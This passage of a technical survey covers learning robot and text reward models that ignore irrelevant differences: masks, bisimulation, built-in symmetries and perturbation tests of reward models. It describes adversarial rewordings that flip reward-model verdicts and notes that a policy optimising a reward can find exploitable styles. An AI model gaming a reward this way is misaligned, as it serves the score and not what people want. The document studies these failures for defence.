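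In the real-robot test, two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The rewards trained with the penalty ranked paths more accurately and varied less when the irrelevant numbers changed. Hwang and colleagues also used each reward to choose a path and measured how far that path fell short of the best one available. This shortfall was 59.4% smaller with perfect masks, and 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks, than with the model without a mask. But the paths came from a fixed test set, which makes this a much weaker test than letting a robot search freely for a high score.

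### When the mask is wrong

If a mask marks an irrelevant number as relevant, the penalty doesn't apply to that number, so the robot may learn to respond to it, as it might without a mask. If the mask marks a relevant number as irrelevant, the penalty pushes the reward towards ignoring a number that should affect it.

The demonstrations can outweigh the penalty if the number is needed to explain them. This is the main advantage over deletion, which removes the number whatever the data show. But the demonstrations can't correct a mistake in the mask where they are ambiguous, which is also where the robot most needs the mask. If the owner cares about both the laptop and the person, but the mask leaves out the person, a reward based on the laptop alone explains every path in the kitchen and incurs no penalty.

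Instructions also leave out many things that matter, such as not knocking over a vase, so a mask based only on the instruction may train the robot to ignore those things. Similar penalties for text reward models carry the same risk.

### Asking people directly

Another option is to ask people why they prefer one path to another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red. An ordinary reward model ranked 98% of pairs of paths correctly with these colours, but only 54% after the colours were swapped. The paper's method turns a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the network's internal representation. It trains the part of the reward along that direction to explain the preference,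 and penalises the rest of the reward for differing between the two paths.

Together with data from a second task in which the larger cube was blue, this raised accuracy after the colour swap to 82%, compared with 60% when training on both tasks without the reasons. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, which matters because writing reasons takes time. However, the reasons were generated automatically, and people may give incomplete or mistaken ones.

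*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find features missing from a robot's reward. The model compares a person's demonstration with the path that scores highest under the robot's current reward. It proposes one missing feature that could explain the difference, such as distance from a laptop, and writes code to compute it. The robot then relearns its reward with this feature and repeats the process until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

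On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, this method scored 0.90 at keeping a mug away from a laptop when the destination changed. Asking the language model to write the whole reward without comparing paths scored 0.63. The method had no advantage when the robot had to keep away from a person, with scores of 0.66 and 0.67. The simulated experiments also used the true features to decide when the robot's path was close enough, which wouldn't be possible with a real user.

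This method starts with few features and adds more, while *Masked IRL* starts with all 19 numbers and discourages the use of some. Starting small avoids many accidental correlations, but the robot will ignore a feature that matters if no demonstration reveals it.

People can also judge which paths are alike without having to name any features. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show people three paths and ask which two are most similar. This is close to asking for the partition itself, since paths that differ only in irrelevant ways should seem alike. If A and P are the similar paths and N is the odd one out, training reduces

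max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two paths in the learned representation and α is the margin by which N should be further away. The robot then learns rewards from this representation instead of the raw state.

In a study with ten people, the learned representation was twice as good at predicting the relevant features as a random one. It also helped the robot learn the preferences of people who hadn't contributed to it, though the benefit was much smaller than in simulations. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when one path matched in distance from the laptop and another in height above the table. They then had to decide which feature mattered more, although the method was meant to avoid asking about preferences. Bobu and colleagues had told the participants in advance which two features to consider, so the study doesn't show that similarity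 judgements can reveal features nobody has thought of.

Relevance can also depend on the situation. For example, a robot's distance from a stove hardly matters when the stove is off. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) argued for teaching robots features separately, before they learn how to combine them into a reward. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) builds on this idea by asking people in which of two states the robot better respects a feature, such as distance from the stove. People can also answer that the states are equivalent, which is direct evidence that a difference doesn't matter in that context.

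In simulations, this method needed up to ten times fewer preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy, not counting the questions about features. But it sometimes failed to learn that distance was irrelevant when the stove was off or the cup was empty, because randomly chosen questions rarely covered those cases. In a study with 12 people, ratings of how well the robot had captured their preferences improved over the first 50 questions and then levelled off. The participants also disagreed about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Six gave broadly the same answer, and the other six gave five variations.

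## Building symmetries of the task into a learned reward

Asking people or language models which differences matter can give wrong or incomplete answers, but sometimes an engineer already knows enough about the task not to ask. If a room works the same way when mirrored and its owner values the left and right shelves equally, the engineer doesn't need to collect comparisons to find out whether left and right matter. The engineer can build the symmetry into the system so that it holds exactly, even for states that never appear in the data.

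### Merging states that lead to the same rewards

Once the reward is given, an AI can merge bisimilar states without losing anything the reward depends on. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same chance of leading to each group of bisimilar states. This is the lumpability condition from physics with actions and rewards added.

The definition refers to itself, but repeated splitting still finds the groups. The procedure starts by grouping states that give equal rewards. If two members of a group have different chances of reaching some group, it separates them, and it repeats this step until nothing changes.

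For example, suppose the tidying robot is waiting while a plate rests on a shelf:

| Plate | Reward per step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| secure | 1 | secure |
| near the edge | 1 | near the edge (80%) or broken (20%) |
| broken | 0 | broken |

The secure plate and the plate near the edge start in the same group, because both earn one point now. Only the plate near the edge can break, so the next round separates them. A lamp that stays as it is and doesn't affect the plate never causes a split.

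Groups don't show how different two states are, so researchers also use a bisimulation metric, which gives each pair of states a distance. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, write its general form as a weighted sum of the difference in reward now and the difference in what happens next. With weights of 1 and γ, the discount factor, this is

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ W(x′, y′)

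W is the average distance between the possible next states, after pairing them up in the way that makes this average smallest. If the robot has several actions, the original metric uses the one with the largest difference. With γ at 0.9, the distances for the plate are:

d(secure, broken) = 1 + 0.9 × d(secure, broken), so d = 10

d(secure, edge) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × d(secure, edge) + 0.2 × 10), so d ≈ 6.43

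The plate near the edge is therefore far from the secure one, even though both earn the same reward now. In this example, the distances equal the differences in long-run value, since a secure plate is worth 10 points, a plate near the edge is worth 3.57, and a broken plate is worth nothing. For two states that differ only in the lamp, the distance d satisfies d = 0.9d, so it is zero.

Bisimulation relies on the reward to determine which differences matter, and can only extend that choice to the rest of the AI's model. If every state had zero reward, every distance would be zero and all the states would merge. If a faulty reward model gave one point per step for a lit lamp, the lamp-on and lamp-off states would be 10 apart.

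The method in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) discards whatever doesn't influence one particular reward. The AI therefore has to learn its representation again when the reward changes, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Tests with distracting backgrounds

A common test of bisimulation has a simulated robot learn from camera images while an unrelated video plays behind it. The video never affects the reward, so the exact bisimulation metric gives a distance of zero between two images that differ only in the background.

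Practical methods use approximations that take less computation, and most consider only the actions that the current policy takes. This restriction can undo the guarantee. If the policy reacts to the video, the robot may act differently in the same position and earn different rewards, so the method represents the two images differently.

Luo and colleagues compared five such methods with two simpler ones on 370 combinations of task and noise. DBC, a commonly used bisimulation method, consistently did worst. SAC, a standard learning algorithm with no special defence against distraction, did well. DeepMDP, which trains a network to predict the reward and its own next internal state without a metric, also did well. But the best results came from two metric methods, SimSR on tasks where the robot reads its state directly and RAP on tasks with images.

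However, the metric may not have made the difference. Luo and colleagues found that SimSR relied heavily on also predicting its next internal state. When they gave DeepMDP a standard step that rescales a network's internal values, its score on a hard finger-turning task rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, about the same as SimSR's.

They also trained separate networks on the metric alone and measured how well these filtered out noise. Let P be the average distance between two observations of the same underlying state with different noise, and N the average distance between two randomly chosen observations. The score is

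(N − P) / (N + P)

The score is 1 if the network ignores the noise completely and 0 if changing the noise affects it as much as switching to a random observation. Training on the metric alone removed some noise, but less than training the network to predict its own next state.

Even the choice of distraction affects the conclusions. Greyscale videos, which much of the earlier work used, were barely harder than a clean background. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest of the six image settings.

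Freed and colleagues used a harder benchmark, in which the background, the robot's colours and the camera angle all change. Their method, VIBES, trains an internal state to predict rewards and its own next value. A second network predicts that next value from the full history. If its predictions are better than those made from the internal state, the internal state has lost useful information. The table shows some of the scores, both averaged over six tasks and for one task in which an arm must reach a target.

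| Method | Six tasks | Reaching a target |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 |
| HRSSM, also based on bisimulation | 599 | 598 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 |
| DreamerV3, which reconstructs images | 277 | 332 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 |

The target's position changes between attempts, but the arm can't move it. Freed and colleagues suspect that many methods focus on what the robot's actions affect and so represent the target poorly. If so, these methods have excess invariance, because they have learned to ignore part of the goal along with the background.

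Their theory also explains why predicting rewards isn't enough to remove distractions. An internal state that stored the entire history would predict everything it needs to, including the rewards, but would still contain the video. Limiting how much the state can hold creates pressure to drop the video.

An AI doesn't always need to ignore the background to perform well. In a cube-lifting task with 88 indoor scenes, 8% of the images that VIBES treated as most similar to a given image shared its scene, compared with 41% for DreamerV3. Yet DreamerV3, which had three times as many parameters, did about as well on the task. A network can represent an irrelevant difference without acting on it, as long as it has enough capacity to represent the relevant ones too.

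### Symmetries that also change the actions

Bisimulation misses some equivalences because it always compares the same action in both states. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, give the example of a two-by-two grid. Suppose a robot has to reach the top right cell. It has to go right from the top left cell and up from the bottom right cell. These two situations are mirror images, but bisimulation treats them as different because going right reaches the goal from the top left and hits a wall from the bottom right.

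To merge them, we have to relabel the actions as well as the states. A decision problem is group-invariant if, for every transformation g in a symmetry group,

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a)

where P is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. In words, transforming the state and the action together changes neither the reward nor how the world responds.

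The optimal value is then invariant too. To see why, compute it in rounds, starting from V₀ = 0 for every state:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′)]

V₀ is invariant because it is zero everywhere. Now suppose Vₖ is invariant. Each action available in the transformed state gs is ga for exactly one action a available in s, and each next state is gs′ for exactly one s′, so we can write the formula for Vₖ₊₁(gs) in terms of ga and gs′. Every reward, probability and value in it then equals the corresponding one for s, so Vₖ₊₁(gs) = Vₖ₊₁(s). The rounds converge to the optimal value V*, so V*(gs) = V*(s).

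The same steps show that taking ga in gs has the same value as taking a in s. So if a is the best action in s, ga is the best action in gs, and the best policy is equivariant. *Reinforcement Learning Using Known Invariances* (Cioba, Kayal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this result for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

If the robot stands exactly between two equally messy shelves, the mirror leaves the state unchanged but swaps "left" and "right". An equivariant policy can't choose either side for certain, so it has to give both the same probability.

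### How much a symmetry saves

A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one that does nothing, and four reflections. Suppose a robot moves on a five-by-five grid with its goal in the centre. The symmetries divide the 25 cells into six orbits:

| Cells | Orbits | Cells in each |
|---|---|---|
| the centre | 1 | 1 |
| on the middle row or column | 2 | 4 |
| on a diagonal | 2 | 4 |
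| all the others | 1 | 8 |

The reduction is about fourfold instead of eightfold because some symmetries leave some cells in place. The size of an orbit is the number of symmetries divided by the number that leave a given member in place. A cell on the middle row, other than the center, stays in place under two of the eight symmetries, so its orbit has four members. Such cells make up a smaller share of larger grids. On a 101-by-101 grid, 10,201 cells form 1,326 orbits, a 7.7-fold reduction.

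If the goal can be anywhere, the state has to include both the robot's position and the goal's. The small grid then has 625 states, which form 91 orbits. If the goal is always in the same corner and the state records only the robot's position, the only nontrivial symmetry left is reflection across the diagonal through that corner. The 25 states then form 15 orbits.

A system has less to learn when there are fewer orbits. Cioba and colleagues prove that building in a group of symmetries divides their bound on regret by the size of the group. Regret is the total reward the system loses while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. In tests on a frozen-lake game with the eight symmetries of the square, the version with built-in symmetries consistently had lower regret than the ordinary one, although with limited training the gap did not always match the theory.

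Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar reduction in the number of episodes in which a system performs badly. Their formula divides the numbers of states and actions by the sizes of their orbits, which is exact only if all the orbits are the same size. The orbits on the small grid differ in size, so the formula would overstate the saving there.

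### Ways to build a symmetry in

Perhaps the simplest method is averaging. To score a state and an action, apply every symmetry to both, score each version with an ordinary reward model, and take the mean:

R_avg(s, a) = average over g of R(gs, ga)

The result is exactly invariant whatever the original model does, because transforming the input only changes the order of the scores. For the square, this takes eight evaluations instead of one. Cioba and colleagues instead average a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, so that every prediction based on the averaged kernel is invariant.

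Averaging can also make a policy equivariant, but it has to undo each transformation before taking the mean. If the robot chooses "left" in the mirrored room, that counts as "right" in the original room. Asking a judge to compare two answers in both orders uses the same idea.

Engineers can instead constrain the network's layers. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of how tidy the left and right shelves are. Mirror symmetry requires the two weights to be equal, so the network needs only one weight for both. Deeper networks share weights in more complicated patterns. This makes the symmetry exact without extra evaluations, but it requires a special design for each symmetry group.

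A third option is to add transformed copies of the training data. If someone preferred one path to another, the mirrored pair gets the same label. This works with any network, but it encourages the symmetry without guaranteeing it. It also fails if the engineer forgets to transform the actions. Zhang, Fang and Lan (2026), in *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that several popular methods often transform only the states. Mirroring a picture of the room while keeping the label "go left" makes the policy invariant to the mirror when it should be equivariant.

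A symmetric reward can still lead to lopsided behaviour if a planner searches at random. A planner that samples a few hundred candidate plans may find a good one on the left and miss its mirror image on the right. In *Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Zhao, Howell and colleagues (2024) solve this by adding the transformed versions of every sampled action to the candidates. Their planner also requires symmetry in its learned reward and environment models, its policy and its value estimates.

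These methods suit rooms, robots and board games better than text. No short list of operations generates all the ways to rephrase an answer, so for language models exact symmetries are usually limited to simple cases such as swapping the order of two answers.

### Symmetric rewards and symmetric policies

Most of this research imposes symmetry on the policy or the value estimates, and much less of it concerns the reward itself.

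| Work | What has to be symmetric | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cioba and colleagues | predictions of reward plus future value | the environment |
| Mazouz and colleagues | the whole decision problem | known in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | value estimates | the environment |
| Zhao and colleagues | reward model, environment model, policy and value | a model inside the planner |

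None of these four uses people's comparisons to learn what those people want. So the gains show that symmetry helps a system pursue a given reward, but only suggest that it would also help people specify one.

The distinction is easy to miss in *PRISM* (van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which reports some of the largest recent gains. The researchers trained simulated robots on several goals at once, with the reward for one goal arriving only at the end of each episode. One network estimated the missing reward at each step. A separate penalty made the policy respond to a mirrored state with the mirrored action. The researchers measured hypervolume, which reflects both the quality and the range of the trade-offs between goals that a system can achieve.

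| Robot | Gain over training with the delayed reward | Gain over training with the reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| hopper | 88% | 22% |
| walker | 43% | 13% |
| half-cheetah | 132% | 32% |
| swimmer | 11% | 0% |

These gains combine the effects of both parts. Removing the symmetry penalty made performance worse, but the penalty acted on the policy, so the reward network could still treat left and right differently.

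Constraining the policy to be equivariant can hide a lopsided reward. If the room and the starting positions are symmetric, an equivariant policy visits each state as often as its mirror image, so it earns the same total from a lopsided reward as from that reward's average over the symmetry group. During training, the constraint therefore has the same effect as averaging the reward. But if someone later gives the original reward to a planner without this constraint, the robot will favour one side. Building the symmetry into the reward avoids this.

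### The vase

An exact symmetry is dangerous when the task is only nearly symmetric. Suppose someone puts a vase in one cell of the five-by-five grid, off the diagonals and the middle lines, and entering that cell costs 8 points. The cell belongs to the orbit of eight. For each cell in that orbit, exactly one of the eight symmetries leads to the vase, so averaging gives

8 / 8 = 1

The averaged reward now has a penalty of 1 in eight cells, seven of which are empty. It has excess sensitivity in the empty cells, because the robot has no reason to avoid them, and excess invariance at the vase, because it no longer distinguishes the vase from those seven cells. If going round the vase takes two extra steps, each with a penalty of 1, the robot will walk straight through the vase under the averaged reward, although it should go round it under the true reward.

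How bad the error is depends on where the vase stands. If it stands on a diagonal or a middle line, averaging would leave a penalty of 2 in each of four cells. If it stands in the centre, the full penalty of 8 would remain, because a vase there doesn't break the symmetry.

A network with constrained layers also must give all eight cells the same score, but the score depends on its training data. If the data mostly show the robot hitting the vase, the network may learn a penalty close to 8 for every cell, which would lead the robot to avoid the seven empty cells as if each contained a vase.

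Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, prove a limit on how far such errors can spread. Let ε_R be the difference between the true and averaged reward for a given state and action, and ε_P the difference between the true and averaged chances of each next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error in the optimal value is then at most the largest value of

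(ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ)

where V_max is the largest possible value. The vase changes only the reward, so ε_P is zero, and ε_R is 7 at the vase. With γ at 0.9, the bound is 70 points. The actual error may be much smaller, but it can affect cells far from the vase, because the value of a cell depends on the routes that lead from it.

Often the best fix is to add the vase to the state. Rotating the room then rotates the vase with it, and the symmetry is exact again. The frozen-lake game of Cioba and colleagues has all eight symmetries because its state includes the positions of the holes as well as those of the robot and the goal. Chang and colleagues deliberately left the obstacles out of the state in their grid, so rotating the state moved the robot and the goal but not the obstacles.

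### Using a symmetry only where it holds

It is easy to leave something out of the state by accident, so Chang and colleagues developed a method that detects where a symmetry fails. They train two networks to predict what happens next and, if needed, the reward. One network has to respect the symmetry, and the other doesn't have to. Both can make the same predictions where the symmetry holds, but only the unconstrained network can be right where it fails, so an unusually large disagreement between them suggests a failure.

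A third network, the gate, learns to recognise these places. It outputs λ = 1 where the symmetry seems to fail and λ = 0 elsewhere. The value estimate is then

Q(s, a) = (1 − λ) Q_sym(s, a) + λ Q_free(s, a)

so the system uses the symmetric estimate wherever it can and the free one where it must. The policy switches in the same way, and uses its free version if the gate has flagged any action in the current state.

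A perfect gate would remove the error entirely. If the gate flagged only the cell with the vase, the averaged reward would still contain a penalty of 1 in the seven empty cells, and the bound would fall from 70 to 10. The result could be better in practice, because the symmetric network would no longer learn from the flagged cell.

One test closely resembles the vase example. In layouts with 10 and 30 obstacles, half of the obstacles were passable, but crossing them earned a negative reward. The partially equivariant system earned the highest returns in both layouts, averaged over five runs. In the version with solid obstacles, it matched the strictly symmetric system when there were no obstacles. As obstacles were added, it kept performing well, while the strict system deteriorated fastest. With a realistic robot arm, the strict system became unstable or collapsed.

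The method needs extra networks and training time, and it improves little on ordinary learning when a symmetry fails almost everywhere, as the symmetry between up and down does under gravity. On a swimming robot whose symmetry is nearly exact, the strict version ended up performing slightly better.

A more basic problem for rewards learned from people is that the gate flags any asymmetry the free network finds in the data, whether or not it reflects what people want. If nobody compared a path through the vase with a path around it, both networks would rate the cell as harmless. If the labellers happened to see better paths on the left, the free network might learn a higher reward for the left, and the gate would preserve it.

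### Invariances that networks learn by themselves

A symmetric task doesn't guarantee that a network trained on it will treat symmetric states alike. Halvagal, Lee and Chung trained two networks to find the goal in a maze with six left-or-right choices. They trained one with DQN, which learns the value of each action, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both networks had the same architecture up to the output and solved the maze reliably.

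The researchers then compared the networks' internal representations of pairs of states. DQN represented states similarly when they were equivalent under the maze's symmetries. PPO represented states similarly when they had the same best action, even if they were in unrelated parts of the maze.

Grouping states by symmetry is very different from grouping them by best action. Only 2.4% of all pairs of states were symmetric, while 30% shared a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were symmetric.

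DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently, which could have explained the result. To check, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA, which collects data as PPO does but learns values as DQN does. Its representations resembled DQN's, so the training objective seems to be the main cause. They found a similar but weaker pattern in a pole-balancing task and in the video game Pong, where they could test only a rough mirror symmetry.

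This difference between DQN and PPO may matter when someone reuses a network. After switching from one Atari game to another, DQN mostly learned the new game faster than from scratch, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. DQN's one clear failure was the switch from Space Invaders to Pong, where the mirror symmetry runs in the other direction. Each result comes from three runs, and the results show only a correlation between representing symmetries and transferring well.

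Grouping states by action could be a problem for reward models. A dropped pencil and a dropped knife call for the same action, picking the object up, but leaving the knife on the floor is much worse. A network that has learned mainly what to do may represent the two situations as nearly the same, which would make it a poor base for a reward model. The experiments didn't include reward models trained on human comparisons, so it is unclear how often this happens.

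Halvagal and colleagues examined a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, by describing a simplified version of the maze in its prompt. The model represented states with the same best action similarly, however the prompt described the maze. It represented the maze's symmetries clearly when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, but not when the prompt listed the same connections one by one.

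## Testing whether a reward model reacts to irrelevant changes

Exact symmetries rarely cover differences in wording, so engineers usually train a reward model for text first and then check whether it reacts to changes that should not matter. A perturbation test changes one aspect of an input and measures whether the score or the ranking changes.

### The procedure

A tester has to:

1. Choose a change that someone has judged irrelevant, such as extra spaces around punctuation.
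2. Apply it to the prompt, to one answer, or to both answers.
3. Check that the meaning survived.
4. Score the original and the changed version, and compare both the scores and the rankings.
5. Work out whether chance could explain the difference.

The test is valid only if the tester was right to treat the change as irrelevant. If the change matters, a reward model that correctly reacts to it will fail.

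Simple edits, such as adding spaces, preserve the meaning by design. Automatic rewrites may not, so testers often check them with a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. They compare the lists for the original and the rewrite by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 for some of the rewrites in *reWordBench*. This is a loose standard. In one of their printed examples, converting text to speech and back turns the answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark".

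Similarity scores also reflect more than meaning. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, compared tweets in standard American English with several other texts:

| Compared with | Similarity |
|---|---|
| an unrelated text | 0.41 on average |
| translations into six languages | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| the same tweet in African American English | 0.92 |
| the same tweet with some letters swapped | 0.96 |

The translations kept the meaning but had lower similarity scores than the tweets with swapped letters. These scores are good for catching rewrites that have gone badly wrong, but people still need to read a sample.

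### Counting flipped verdicts

Suppose a reward model ranks 900 of 1,000 pairs of answers correctly. After a tester rewords the answers, the model ranks 110 of those 900 pairs incorrectly and 30 of the other 100 correctly.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 790 | 110 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 70 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, but 140 verdicts (14%) flip, each in response to a change that should not matter. If the model had lost 70 correct verdicts and gained 70, the flip rate would still be 14%, but accuracy would not have changed. So a test that measures only accuracy can miss most of the excess sensitivity.

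To check whether the fall in accuracy could be due to chance, we only need the 140 pairs that flipped. If losses and gains were equally likely, we would expect about 70 losses, with a standard deviation of √140 / 2 ≈ 5.9. The actual number, 110, is 6.8 standard deviations above that, so chance is a very poor explanation.

Random noise lowers the accuracy of a good model. If rewording flipped each verdict with a probability of 14%, the model would lose about 126 correct verdicts and gain about 14, because it started with far more correct verdicts than wrong ones. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that rewording pushes the model towards wrong answers.

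Testers often compare rankings of answers because raw scores are hard to interpret. Typos in both answers may justify slightly lower scores, but they rarely justify a different ranking. Scales also differ between reward models, so a two-point drop may be large for one model and trivial for another. Training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt constrains only the differences between their scores, so rewording a prompt could shift all of its answers' scores by the same amount without affecting any choice between them.

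A ranking comparison misses any reaction that both answers share, such as a bonus for quotation marks, so a careful tester also reports how each answer's score changes.

### Twenty-eight changes to a standard benchmark

Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to RewardBench, a widely used collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Some of the changes use fixed templates, such as adding a made-up web address. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos. The rest target code, mathematics or requests that a model should refuse. The researchers tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of December 2024. Seven of these score each answer, and three compare both answers and pick one.

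The clearest result comes from RewardBench's maths problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to 73% in the case they highlight. Scores fell for the correct solutions and rose for the wrong ones. The models had apparently learned to reward the box as well as the mathematics. This showed up in the rankings because the swap changed the two solutions in opposite ways, so the effects on their scores didn't cancel.

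Several changes pushed accuracy below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so the benchmark's ranking depended partly on how the answers were written. Other changes barely affected accuracy but shifted the raw scores a lot. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the drops in accuracy as a lower bound on how strongly reward models react to irrelevant changes.

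Some of the 28 changes are less clearly irrelevant than others. One encodes the prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter by two places, but the accompanying instructions describe a shift of 13. A reward model that fails here may be unable to decode the question. Another adds the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. The programs run as before, but a reviewer could reasonably mark down correct code for misleading comments. The format swap keeps the question readable and gives a reviewer no such reason to lower the score.

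The benchmark also tests reward models on their own, so it doesn't measure how much a flipped verdict harms a system trained on their scores. Wu and colleagues did later train a less sensitive reward model and use it. All ten models tested are now two years old.

### Testing confidence instead of verdicts

An irrelevant change can leave a reward model's ranking of two answers the same but greatly reduce its confidence in that ranking. If the better answer's lead shrinks from 3 points to 0.5, the model's confidence under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 95% to 62%. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for such drops in confidence.

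For each pair, they subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. The effect size is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation. In the example above, counting each lost verdict as 1, each gained one as −1 and the rest as 0 gives an effect size of 0.08 / 0.37 ≈ 0.22.

To test for significance, they assume that the change has no systematic effect, so that each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A program then gives every difference a random sign, recomputes the test statistic (the mean divided by its standard error), and repeats this B times. If c of these random results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

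p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of the 999 random results is as large as the real one, p is 0.001. The method doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve, which is useful because confidence values often cluster near 0% or 100%.

Zang and colleagues tried ten changes on each model. If none of the changes had an effect and the tests were independent, a 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. They control for this with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures. The standard version sorts the L p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k / L. The k tests with the smallest p-values then count as failures. With ten tests, a single failure needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, but two tests both count as failures if each has a p-value of 0.01 or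 less. Their version sets looser thresholds for groups of changes in which real effects seem common.

They audited 26 reward models and report that 21 failed, though their table of results for chat marks at least one significant drop for 22. The models differed greatly in which changes affected them:

| Change | Models with a significant drop in confidence, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| emphasis marks in the prompt | 2 |
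| spaces around the prompt's punctuation | 3 |
| typos in the prompt | 11 |
| an irrelevant web link after the prompt | 13 |
| synonyms in the answers | 20 |
| answers translated into another language | 22 |

The two most common failures, on synonyms and translation, are also the weakest evidence that the models are too sensitive. Zang and colleagues write that these changes "alter the semantic core" of the answer, although elsewhere they describe the core as unchanged. If someone asks a question in English and gets two answers in a language they can't read, they have a good reason to be less sure which is better. The web link affected half of the models, and that reaction is harder to justify.

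The test also checks only for falls in confidence. One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, became more confident when the answers used headings and lists, with an effect size of −0.49. This effect is larger in magnitude than most of the recorded failures, and a two-sided test would have detected it, but here it counts as a pass.

Zang and colleagues checked whether failing the audit matters for training. They took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used each to train two language models. One trained on ordinary prompts, and the other on prompts with typos and similar noise, along with instructions that encouraged varied styles of answer. GPT-5 then judged which of the two gave better answers. The riskier the reward model, the worse the model trained on noisy prompts did in this comparison, with a rank correlation of −0.88.

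This is some of the best evidence that these reactions harm the trained system, but it covers only ten reward models and a training environment filled with the same changes as the audit. It doesn't show that a high-risk reward model does more harm in ordinary training, where a language model has to find the exploitable styles on its own.

### Searching for a change that flips the verdict

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for changes that cause failures instead of applying a fixed list of changes. The paper calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if the model ranks the pair correctly but some change reverses its ranking without altering the content or how people rank the pair. To find such a change, a program first identifies the words that most affect each answer's score. GPT-4o then replaces those words with near-synonyms, and the process repeats until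 the model's ranking reverses.

Another method adds a warning to the better answer that it may be harmful or misleading, and a note to the worse one that it is helpful and safe. This change is probably relevant, since an answer that warns readers not to trust it is arguably worse, even if everything else in it is true.

The paper then tests whether a simple classifier can use a reward model's internal activity to distinguish the original pairs from those GPT-4o had reworded until they flipped. On a set of harmlessness comparisons, the classifier was right 51–56% of the time across four reward models when it used the raw activity, which is close to guessing. It was right 92–95% of the time when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. The gap was smaller on questions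 about facts, where the classifier was right 68–82% of the time with the raw activity and 79–96% with the sparse features.

This could help engineers flag suspicious pairs while a reward model is in use. However, the classifier compared rewrites that flipped the verdict with untouched originals, so it may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording instead of the flip. Comparing those rewrites with GPT-4o rewrites that didn't change the verdict would show which it had learned.

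A search of this kind shows that flips exist, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. Rare flips could still matter in training, because training a language model to optimise a reward is also a search for wording that scores well.

### Keeping the answer and changing the prompt

A reward model that ignored the prompt would pass every test that only rewords prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, rule this out by scoring each answer under its own prompt, three paraphrases of that prompt, a generic instruction such as "Please respond.", and prompts that belong to other answers.

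The six main reward models in the study passed this check. Pairing an answer with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Depending on the model, 88–99% of answers scored higher under their own prompt than under any of four wrong ones, compared with 20% by chance.

Paraphrasing the prompt had much less effect, accounting for only 1–5% of the variance in scores across these models and a smaller one. This fits Zang and colleagues' finding that changes to the answers generally do more damage than changes to the prompt. But 5% of the variance corresponds to shifts of about 0.22 standard deviations, which could still reorder two answers with close scores if they shifted by different amounts. A second language model rated 90% of the paraphrases as preserving the task, and restricting the analysis to those hardly changed the average shift.

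Companies also use reward models to filter training data, by keeping the top-scoring answers from a large pool. The same study shows that a constant added to the scores of all the answers to a prompt then affects which prompts' answers are kept.

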